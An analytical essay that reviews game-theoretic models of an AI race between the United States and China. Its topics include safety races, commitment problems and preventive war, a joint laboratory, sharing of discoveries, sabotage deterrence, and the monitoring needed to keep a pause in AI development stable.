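Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will therefore overtake if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can't afford to be safer than that, so its safety is

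*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster and otherwise works. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. At an exact tie, neither team takes any precautions and disaster is certain. This is the clearest formal support for the view that a lead increases safety, though under the same formula halving the enmity increases safety as much as doubling the lead.

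Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extend the model with an agreement to share the prize. If the winner must give half of it to causes that every team values as highly as its own victory, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.5. The leader with a lead of 0.3 can then choose a safety of 0.6. Bova and colleagues find that such an agreement can in theory secure full safety and leave every firm better off, if the firms make it before a clear leader emerges. They also find that firms gain most from it when the competition is most dangerous. In this model, a tie makes an unregulated race very dangerous, so it is a good time to agree on sharing the prize.

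### When it is dangerous to know

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The chance of disaster depends on what they know:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
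| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about either side's capability expects an even chance of winning. Cutting safety a little would improve that chance only slightly and would add a risk of disaster in all the cases where the team was going to win anyway, so the cut isn't worth making. Once the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader can be completely safe in the quarter of pairs that are at least 1 apart in capability. In the closer pairs, each team knows that a small cut could decide the race.

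This complicates a truce, which needs inspections, because both sides may know exactly how close they are if it later collapses. But knowing less is not always safer. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.25, the chance of disaster is 89 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 83 percent if both capabilities are public.

The teams in this model choose their safety once, so they can't use information to reward restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each company watch for signs that its rival has stopped. Each would like to stop if the other did, but worries that the other might be the kind that never stops. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each company prefers to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If detection is faster still, stopping early becomes an equilibrium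 again. A little transparency can therefore be worse than none, which is a reason to build a strong inspection system.

### Four worlds

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team can choose any level of safety, and at the highest enmity a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues change both assumptions. Each state either races or pauses, and losing control of AI can be much worse than losing the race, even if the winner takes everything. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe brings a loss of *C*. A state that wins after pausing never causes a catastrophe, while a state that wins after racing causes one with probability 1 − *s*.

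The calculations below are original but use the formulas in Roussel and colleagues' appendix. The parameters are *W* = 1 (the winner takes everything), *s* = 0.85 (a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe), and σ = 0.1.

A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. If the two are tied, this raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. Keeping the truce is then worth 0.5, and breaking it is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), where *C* is how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe victory is. The truce is the better choice once *C* reaches about 1.59.

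If its rival is racing, pausing would cut the state's chance of winning to 18 percent, and the rival would probably win and might cause a catastrophe anyway. Racing therefore remains the best reply until *C* reaches about 8.86. When *C* is between 1.59 and 8.86, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria.

| Capability gap | A mutual pause is an equilibrium if *C* is at least | A mutual race is an equilibrium if *C* is at most |
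|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 3.56 | 1.35 |

At a gap of 0.2, the two thresholds switch order. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses while the follower races, and neither a mutual pause nor a mutual race is an equilibrium. The leader is content to pause because it still has a 62 percent chance of winning safely. The follower races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent.

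Roussel and colleagues' model has four "worlds." In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they could end up racing or pausing. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower doesn't. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

In this model, parity makes a truce possible at a lower perceived cost of catastrophe, but it also makes a race harder to leave. Suppose both governments put *C* at 3. At a tie, they could be in a stable truce with no risk of catastrophe or in a stable race with a 15 percent risk. At a gap of 0.2, the follower would race alone, and the risk would be about 6 percent.

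Whether a state should pause depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. If *C* is 2, a state level with its rival should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 79 percent likely to pause. That threshold falls to 48 percent if *C* is 3 and to 13 percent if *C* is 6. A race can remain an equilibrium even at values of *C* where modest trust would be enough to end it.

### Who is most tempted to cheat

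Roussel and colleagues claim that the temptation to sprint peaks at a tie, which is true if temptation is measured by the gain in the chance of winning. Racing against a pausing rival raises that chance by 32 percentage points at a tie, compared with 26 for a follower 0.2 behind and 9 for a leader 0.2 ahead. The gains differ because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle.

But the risk matters too, and a state can cause a catastrophe only if it wins. The level state gains its 32 points by accepting a 12 percent risk of catastrophe, while the follower gains its 26 points by accepting a risk of less than 6 percent. The follower gains more for each unit of risk, so only a worse catastrophe would deter it. The threshold for a mutual pause therefore rises from 1.59 at a tie to 3.56 at a gap of 0.2.

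By the same formulas, a race is hardest to avoid at a gap of about 0.13, where it is the only equilibrium for any *C* up to about 3.10, compared with 1.59 at a tie. In this model, therefore, a follower that is behind but still within reach threatens a truce more than a level rival does.

The follower is more reluctant to pause because a pause leaves the odds of winning unchanged, so a follower with a 12 percent chance would still have a 12 percent chance. If the truce instead divided the benefits equally, the leader would have to give something up. Under either kind of truce, the more reluctant state concedes less when the two states are closer. This is a better argument for Goldstein and Salib's claim than momentum, since it doesn't depend on the payoff being flat at a tie.

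Subversion may also be temporary. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose once, but under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader slows down alone until the follower catches up, and then both slow down. In one of their examples, a leader with a small lead does best with this strategy if the follower will stop when it catches up. If the follower will never stop, the leader does better to race from the start, though slowing down until the follower catches up lowers its expected profits by only about 1.5 percent. A leader could thus be nearly indifferent between the two and still race because it expects the follower to keep going after catching up.

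### Which curve fits AI

How much of this applies to the United States and China depends on how steep the curve is. Doubling σ to 0.2 halves the slope at a tie, from 2.5 to 1.25. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause between level states becomes an equilibrium at a *C* of about 0.76 instead of 1.59, and a mutual race stops being an equilibrium above 2.16 instead of 8.86. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence therefore makes it easier to start a truce and much easier to end a race.

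The best evidence would measure how much a small difference in AI capability changes the result of a conflict. Researchers could have AI systems of one generation attack a simulated network while systems of another generation defend it. If a system a few months newer nearly always won, the curve would be steep at a tie. If it won only slightly more often, and defences collapsed only when the gap was large, Goldstein and Salib's curve would be closer to the truth. Hirshleifer cited data of this kind from the Second World War, but they are about armies, and nobody knows whether an AI contest would resemble a battle. Cyberattacks are also only part of what a decisive advantage would require, and researchers could not safely test whether a given lead would overcome a nuclear deterrent.

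It would also help to know whether leads grow. If rivals usually catch up within months, sprinting from a tie gains little lasting advantage. Government spending is weaker evidence, because a government that spends more when its rival catches up may be responding to a steep curve or may simply be frightened.

Even a well-measured curve would not reveal *C*, which depends on what governments believe. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain summary of Roussel and colleagues' work from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, the group accepts that it has not shown that the threshold for a pause has been crossed. It reads current investment and rhetoric as signs that the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. At a tie, though, the same behaviour would fit any *C* up to 8.86. Two governments could already fear a catastrophe enough to keep a truce, yet still race because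 each expects the other to.

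## Why a truce that both sides want may not hold

The American and Chinese governments could both prefer a truce to a race, and each know that the other does, yet still fail to keep a truce because one of them would later gain by breaking it. This is called a commitment problem. The theory comes from research on why states go to war when they could agree on the likely result beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting.

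### Why a better deal exists

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, suppose one state would win a war with probability *p*, and the two states would lose *c*₁ and *c*₂ by fighting, measured as shares of the prize. Both then prefer to war any deal that gives the first state between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. Changing the odds moves this range, so a state that would probably win gets a larger share, but the range doesn't close.

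The result assumes that neither state likes gambling and that the prize can be divided. The second assumption looks doubtful if the prize is control of superintelligence. Fearon answers that states can nearly always get around this by paying each other, linking one issue to another or drawing lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts.

One obstacle to a deal is that states know things about their own strength that they can't credibly reveal. If both players were sure of winning, each would demand at least $80 and no split would work. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan knew its army was better than the Russians thought. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it said so, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it. An AI project has a similar problem, because proving how good its best model is may mean revealing how the model works.

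The commitment problem is different because it can defeat a deal even when neither side has any secrets.

### A follower that attacks now

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different causes of war. A state that is about to become stronger has to promise its rival future concessions to avoid war, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep those promises.

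In this example with invented numbers, two states have 100 to divide this year and 900 over all later years. A war destroys 20 percent of whatever is left to divide, and the winner takes the rest. Today each state has an even chance of winning. Next year the state leading the AI race will finish its AI, which will raise its chance of winning to 90 percent.

If the follower attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 400, and so can the leader. An even split would give each of them 500, so both would prefer it.

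But the follower can count only on what it believes the leader will actually hand over. The leader can give up all of this year's 100. Next year, it could get 0.9 × 0.8 × 900 = 648 by fighting, so it won't accept less, which leaves at most 252 for the follower. The best offer the follower can believe is therefore 352. It expects more from war now, so it attacks, and the war destroys 200 that the two could have shared.

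If the leader's chance were going to rise only to 80 percent, the follower could get at most 424 and would stay at peace. It would go to war if the leader's chance were going to rise above about 83 percent. Powell's own condition applies to states that care mostly about the future. War follows if the shift in the odds, multiplied by 1 − *d*, is greater than *d*, where *d* is the fraction that war destroys. When *d* is 20 percent, a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war.

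The two states in this example need not hate or misunderstand each other. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would be tempted to push further. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but the fear did make them more willing to risk war.

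### Before the lead is complete

Goldstein and Salib apply the same reasoning to AI. A country that falls behind in a race may see an attack as its last chance to stop its rival from gaining permanent military supremacy. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues, in Fearon's terms, that a country with a decisive advantage can break any earlier promise because nobody can punish it. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States would offer China a share of the benefits once China could no longer win. By then, China would have no way to hold the United States to the offer.

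A decisive advantage also threatens a truce more than an ordinary shift in power does. In the example, a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning still leaves the follower something, because the leader would suffer losses in a war, but a leader that could disarm its rival without losses would have no reason to leave it anything. The table extends the example, keeping the follower's chance of winning today at 50 percent.

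| The leader's position next year | Most the follower can count on from a deal, if war destroys 20% | The follower attacks now unless war would destroy at least |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning | 424 | 18% |
| 90% chance of winning | 352 | 24% |
| Certain to win, at the usual cost | 280 | 29% |
| Certain to win, at no cost | 100 | 80% |

In the first three rows, the prospect of a moderately destructive war is enough to keep the peace, but in the last row the follower would accept a war that destroyed nearly four-fifths of everything.

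A nuclear war could easily destroy more than that, and Rendall and colleagues cite the two countries' nuclear weapons as one reason to doubt that either would start a preventive war. But Katzke and Futerman fear a limited strike on data centres, which would destroy very little if it went no further. Whether nuclear weapons would deter such a strike therefore depends largely on whether a government believes it could keep the strike limited.

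Some people in Washington already openly discuss attacking Chinese data centres. A Center for a New American Security report by Jacob Stokes urges the US government to plan for extreme measures, including air strikes and cyberattacks on these centres, in case China is about to reach AGI first (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Stokes also calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. In China, 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) described the proposal as pushing technological competition straight towards a hot war. Stokes's scenario shows that the country that is ahead today can also fear suddenly losing its lead.

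The essay on competition and war suggests two ways leaders might make their promises believable. Better lie detection might show whether they mean to keep a treaty, but it wouldn't help much, because a sincere leader can change their mind or lose office. A country could also build an AI that refused to help it dominate others. That would help more, but China would have to check how America had trained the AI and be sure that nobody would retrain it later.

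### When one breakout ends the game

A truce partner can also cheat. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, the threat of retaliation can deter cheating, because a country that cheats in one round suffers in later rounds. But if a country achieves a decisive breakout, there are no later rounds in which to retaliate.

Suppose the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma are yearly incomes of 3 from a truce, 4 from cheating and 2 from a mutual race, and each year counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. A lasting truce is then worth 30. Cheating for one year and racing every year after that is worth 4 + 18 = 22, so the truce holds. But a state whose breakout is decisive collects 4 every year, which is worth 40.

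If the breakout has a chance *r* of succeeding before the rival can answer, cheating is worth 40*r* + 22(1 − *r*), which is more than 30 once *r* passes 44 percent. Patience usually helps cooperation but does little here, since even a state that valued the distant future as highly as the present would cheat if *r* were above 50 percent.

Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Neither can rely on retaliation, however long they expect to live near each other, because whoever is shot will be dead and unable to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is similarly pessimistic about voluntary pauses in AI because they leave the payoffs unchanged.

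These arguments assume that each state wants to win. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers the truce to a successful breakout, so it isn't tempted to break out even if the win would be permanent. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states would fail to cooperate in a pure stag hunt, since they could talk to each other. Talking is less useful when neither state knows which game the other is playing, because a government that secretly wanted to win would also say it was afraid of superintelligence.

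Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused wars by itself. The European powers had been at peace until July 1914 with the same military technology they then took to war. This is less reassuring for AI, because the technology keeps changing, and a breakout that would be useless this year might be decisive next year.

### Whether parity helps

A truce that keeps the two sides level removes the reason for a preventive attack. If the leader's chance in the two-period example stayed at 50 percent, the follower could count on up to 640 from a deal, more than the 400 it could get by fighting.

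Parity is less stable when it is about to end. The follower in the example attacked partly because it still had an even chance of winning. If its chance had been 40 percent, attacking would have been worth only 320, and it would have taken the deal. So a follower is most dangerous when it can still stop the leader but expects to lose that ability soon. That ability depends on its means of attack as well as its AI, so a country could be well behind in AI and still be able to destroy data centres. The same fear could return near the end of a temporary pause if one side had more chips and would pull ahead when development resumed.

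The danger from secret cheating depends on how much a small gain changes the odds of winning. Fearon's condition for first strikes also applies to breakouts. Let *p*₁ be a state's chance of winning if it breaks out first, and *p*₂ its chance if its rival does. If *p*₁ − *p*₂ is greater than the two sides' combined losses from conflict, at least one state will want to break out first, however they divide the benefits.

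Suppose a breakout adds 0.05 to a state's capability, and the state's chance of winning follows the earlier logistic curve, with σ = 0.1. The table shows the minimum combined costs, as a percentage of the prize, for a truce to survive. Where only a lead of 0.3 is decisive, a race that nobody wins is counted as worth half the prize to each side.

| | If any lead wins | If only a lead of 0.3 wins |
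|---|---|---|
| The two states are tied | 24% | 5% |
| One state is 0.2 ahead | 11% | 10% |

A tie therefore makes the truce more fragile if any lead is enough to win, but sturdier if winning takes a large lead. If cheating is possible, Goldstein and Salib's claim about closeness holds only if winning takes a large lead or the truce makes secret gains hard to get.

### A joint laboratory

The proposed joint laboratory is meant to provide such a truce. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a leader could easily share its best model, but a promise to do so isn't credible. A joint laboratory would solve this problem if it were the best in the world, because each country would know that it had access to the most advanced models.

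Goldstein and Salib imagine a merger of leading American and Chinese companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The merged laboratory would offer the highest pay and have the most computing power. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. The two countries would need to split computing power roughly equally, because a model is of little use to a country that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

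In Fearon's terms, the laboratory works by sharing out the sources of power before they can shift the balance. He points to compensation, an old practice in European diplomacy in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, so that they had less reason to attack it.

The plan's main weakness is that it doesn't require either country to give up its own secret project. A country could take everything the joint laboratory learned, add one improvement of its own, and be slightly ahead of what both sides already had. Since any lead can win this contest, the laboratory's work would be an unusually good starting point for a breakout.

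Goldstein and Salib answer that both governments would put their AI investment into the laboratory, so a secret project would have only what was left. This answer is good if progress depends mostly on computing power, which is hard to hide in large amounts, but weaker if progress depends on a few ideas, which a researcher could withhold.

Dividing the computing power raises another problem, because the United States would have to give up a large advantage. Conceding computing power, like conceding strategic territory, weakens a country's position in later bargaining. Powell discusses Fearon's surprising result that the two sides never fight if each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, even though one concession leads to another. In Powell's version, fighting becomes certain only if a single concession shifts the odds by at least *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 percentage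 points if war destroys a fifth of the prize. That is an argument for moving towards an equal split in many small steps. Each country's chips would also have to be where it could keep control of them, since the United States could take back China's half if it were in American data centres.

### Sharing discoveries to keep a follower out

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain that requires less of the leader. They take the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounced nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power.

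In the model, a leader and a follower decide in each period whether to pay for research. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Under the bargain, the follower stops doing research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side breaks the terms, both go back to racing.

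Keeping the gap constant makes the leader's promise credible. When the leader shares technology, the follower stays close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. If the leader paid the follower in cash instead, its lead would grow until the follower was too far behind to threaten it, and the payments would stop. The follower can foresee this and would return to the race before it happened. The leader can foresee that in turn, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal collapses. Stafford and Trager find that this collapse is most likely when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off.

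The bargain often needs a gap of the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it holds when the follower is two discoveries behind. When the gap is one, the follower would rather race because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. When the gap is three or more, the leader would rather race because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. If they reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the bargain fails at every gap because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, though, a large gap can prevent a race because a follower with no real hope of winning drops out.

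When the race is close, the leader is more willing to bargain, but the follower is less willing to accept a deal that preserves the leader's lead, because it would have to give up too much. A closer race may therefore not make such a deal more likely.

Stafford and Trager also consider the bargain without monitoring. If the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research, the deal can still hold when transformative AI is likely to be a long way off or accidents are costly enough. If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one discovery at fixed intervals. This works in some cases but can collapse through bad luck. A leader that has made no discoveries for a while may have nothing to share, and the follower can't tell this from cheating.

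The bargain is weakest at its end, when the leader gets transformative AI first. If that gives the leader a decisive advantage, the follower has accepted defeat in return for help along the way, and the model doesn't include an option for the follower to attack.

The follower may still gain from the bargain for a long time. With the numbers in Stafford and Trager's example, a leader doing research alone takes 25 periods on average to reach transformative AI, and the follower benefits from shared knowledge throughout. But the model assumes that every discovery is equally likely to be the last, so the follower can never tell that the race is about to end. A real government might be able to tell, and would then be in the position of the follower in the two-period example. The bargain could delay a preventive attack without removing the reason for one, unless the leader also agreed to share transformative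 AI itself.

### Threatening to sabotage the rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that doesn't rely on promises. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. They could use covert interference, cyberattacks or even air strikes. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation after a nuclear attack. MAIM instead threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't depend on punishing a state that has already won.

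*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so it is safer to organise the threat. It recommends that rivals discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, start with mild measures, and agree on inspections. Its main example of a provocation is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help.

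Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses its programme whether it halts the project or a rival sabotages it. If the losses are the same, the threat of sabotage gives the state no reason to halt. If halting is worth 0, winning 1 and being sabotaged −*k*, a state is deterred only if the chance of successful sabotage is above 1/(1 + *k*). When *k* is 0, nothing short of certainty is enough. If sabotage also destroys equipment worth a quarter as much as winning, *k* is 0.25 and the chance has to be above 80 percent.

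Sabotage may not be very reliable. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that it would delay projects rather than stop them, since developers can go back to an earlier copy of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. A state could threaten wider attacks to make up for this, but that would raise the risk of war. MIRI also finds the demand for inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to win access to the rival's projects, but a state needs that access to know when to carry out the threat.

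Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and might choose less dangerous methods. They also think large data centres are hard to hide or put underground, and that powerful states could block supplies of advanced chips for months or years. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

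This reply is a stronger case for using sabotage to slow a rival than for using it as a deterrent. Slowing a rival still matters because, in Powell's theory, war results from shifts in power that are rapid as well as large. If sabotage spread the leader's rise over several years, the follower would have less reason to attack all at once. But the sabotage would have to stay limited, or it would itself amount to war.

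Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If so, being level would not reassure either rival much, and each would have to watch the other for the start of a recursion.

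MAIM also requires both sides to remain vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only threat left would be missile strikes, and that this would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly advise against protecting projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

Others recommend nearly the opposite. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If a country could withstand its rival reaching AGI first, the shift in power would be smaller. In the two-period example, moving from the last row of the table to the first raises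 what the follower can count on from 100 to 424, and the follower no longer attacks. But nobody knows whether a country could become resilient against superintelligence, and protections that helped it survive a rival's breakout could also shield its own.

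## How much time a country has to answer cheating

A truce can survive the temptation to cheat if each country has time to discover a rival's secret project and restart its own, because the rival then gains little from cheating and may never start. This time, called the response window, is central to Gan's November 2026 model of an AI pause. The model is the most direct challenge to Goldstein and Salib's claim about closeness, because Gan finds that countries usually have less time to respond when they are more alike.

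### The pause Gan set out to test

Gan mainly criticizes Plan A, the pause from 2035 to 2040 that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in *AI 2040* in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan as a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. *AI 2040* recommends the plan and assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could see what the other was doing. The AI Futures Project estimates that it could find 98.5 percent of existing chips this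 way. In the early 2030s, both countries would raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities. During the pause, they would use their expert-level systems, confined to guarded data centres, to work out how to make superintelligence safe. China would have reason to agree because in this scenario it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

The planners don't expect the deal to last forever. Relations between the two countries could break down, and better hardware could eventually let small hidden clusters train dangerous AI. A country might also use the untraced 1.5 percent of chips for a secret military project, though the AI Futures Project thinks such a project would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Plan A therefore has a deadline, and Gan asks whether the agreement could fail long before then.

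### Why a halted leader stays ahead

Suppose the leader stops and the follower secretly continues. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. Those ideas close a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so they help less as the gap shrinks, and the follower has to close the last part mostly through its own research.

Let *G* be the gap when the leader stops, *a* the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and *δ* the share of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month. If *a* and *δ* stay constant, the number of months the follower needs to catch up is

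*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*).

Before the leader stopped, the follower was advancing by *a* + *δG* a month. If that matched the leader's pace, the leader's raw lead was *G*/(*a* + *δG*) months. The catch-up time equals the raw lead when borrowed ideas supply none of the follower's progress, and is about twice the raw lead when they supply four-fifths of it (*δG*/*a* = 4).

The full model also lets research speed up as chips and AI improve. In its main example, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader and catches up in 12 months. Gan calculated the 81 percent rather than measuring it. He took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and worked out how much borrowing would make them consistent.

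A leader that wants to slow down alone doesn't have to stop completely. It stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In this example, that takes less than 1 percent of the leader's computing power, compared with half at full speed. But the gap still narrows, so the leader will have less time if it later needs to stop.

### Enough monitoring to deter, cheap enough to accept

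Gan's payoffs are 2.5 for a mutual truce, 3.2 for an unanswered breakout, 1.0 for a mutual race and 0.6 for waiting, so without monitoring each country would cheat. Let *m*, the strength of the monitoring, be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a breakout in progress. The probability that a breakout stays undiscovered through a response window of *w* months is then *e*^(−*mw*).

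If inspectors discover the breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff. The threat to restart is credible because 1.0 is better than 0.6. Cheating is therefore worth

3.2 × *e*^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − *e*^(−*mw*)).

A country keeps the truce if this is no more than 2.5, which requires

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* = 0.383/*w*.

With a 12-month window, the monthly chance of discovery, *m*, has to be at least 0.0319, or one discovery every 31 months on average. That is enough to deter cheating, even though a cheat would get away with it 68 percent of the time, because a cheat gains only 0.7 over the truce if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is discovered.

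Neither country will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5, which is how much better the truce is than a race. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m* in the example, so the second condition is that *m* can't be higher than 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Even then, a mutual race is still an equilibrium, so a truce is possible but not guaranteed.

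A cautious government might want much more than deterrence, since it could be wrong about how badly its rival wants to win. Cutting a cheat's chance of success from 68 percent to 10 percent with the same 12-month window would require an *m* of 0.19. Each country would then lose about 5.2, more than twice the value of the truce.

### Why the window shrinks

During a pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, but extra chips bring diminishing returns, so the speed of research doubles only once a year. A secret project that starts later in the pause therefore closes the same gap in less time.

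| Months into the pause | Response window for a follower's breakout (months) | Discoveries per month needed to deter it | Value of the truce after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window for answering cheating falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs so much that both countries would rather race. The capability gap has not changed, so two governments that compared only their best models would miss the danger. An inspection system that was fast enough at the start can also become too slow. Detecting cheating ten months after it begins is soon enough if it began on the first day of the pause, but too late if it began at month 12.

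How long the truce can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the truce can last to month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in the example, and if it costs twice as much, the truce can't start. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering cheating, the truce lasts only to month 10.9, the same as when computing power doubles every three months instead of six. The countries could extend the truce to month 25.5 by also agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research and letting inspectors check it, which makes the truce safer without making a breakout more attractive.

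### When the rivals are more alike

Gan considers two ways rivals can be close. The follower can have more computing power but remain six months behind, or the two can be equal in every respect.

| The two rivals | Response window at the start (months) | Last month in which a truce is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Six months apart, follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months apart, 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
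| Six months apart, 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months apart, equal computing power, nothing borrowed | 4.4 | Never |
| Level, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
| Level, and a nine-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Level, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because it has more chips than the leader had six months earlier. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the follower in the main example, and neither country would pay for that. Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the critical window to 3.45 months, so a truce can start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

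When the rivals are level, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once, so if any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Otherwise the result depends on how large a decisive lead has to be. Gan measures this as the progress a country could make in a given number of months at full speed from the start of the pause. If a decisive lead is six months of progress, no truce is possible at the baseline cost of monitoring, although by the same formula one could last to about month 11 if monitoring cost half as much. If it is 12 months, a truce is possible until month 12.4. The size of a decisive lead also determined whether a tie tempts states to sprint, and in both cases parity is much safer if winning takes a large lead.

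Two assumptions in Gan's main example make the comparison with unequal rivals look more damaging to Goldstein and Salib than it is. The first is that a breakout by the leader takes 12 months to become decisive, however many chips the leader has installed. If growing computing power shortens that time, the truce between a leader and a follower ends at month 12.4, as it does between equals. The second is that a follower's breakout counts as decisive as soon as it passes the paused leader, even though the leader in this example would restart on schedule and still reach the top of the capability scale first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower's cheating would be harmless and the leader's would be the problem.

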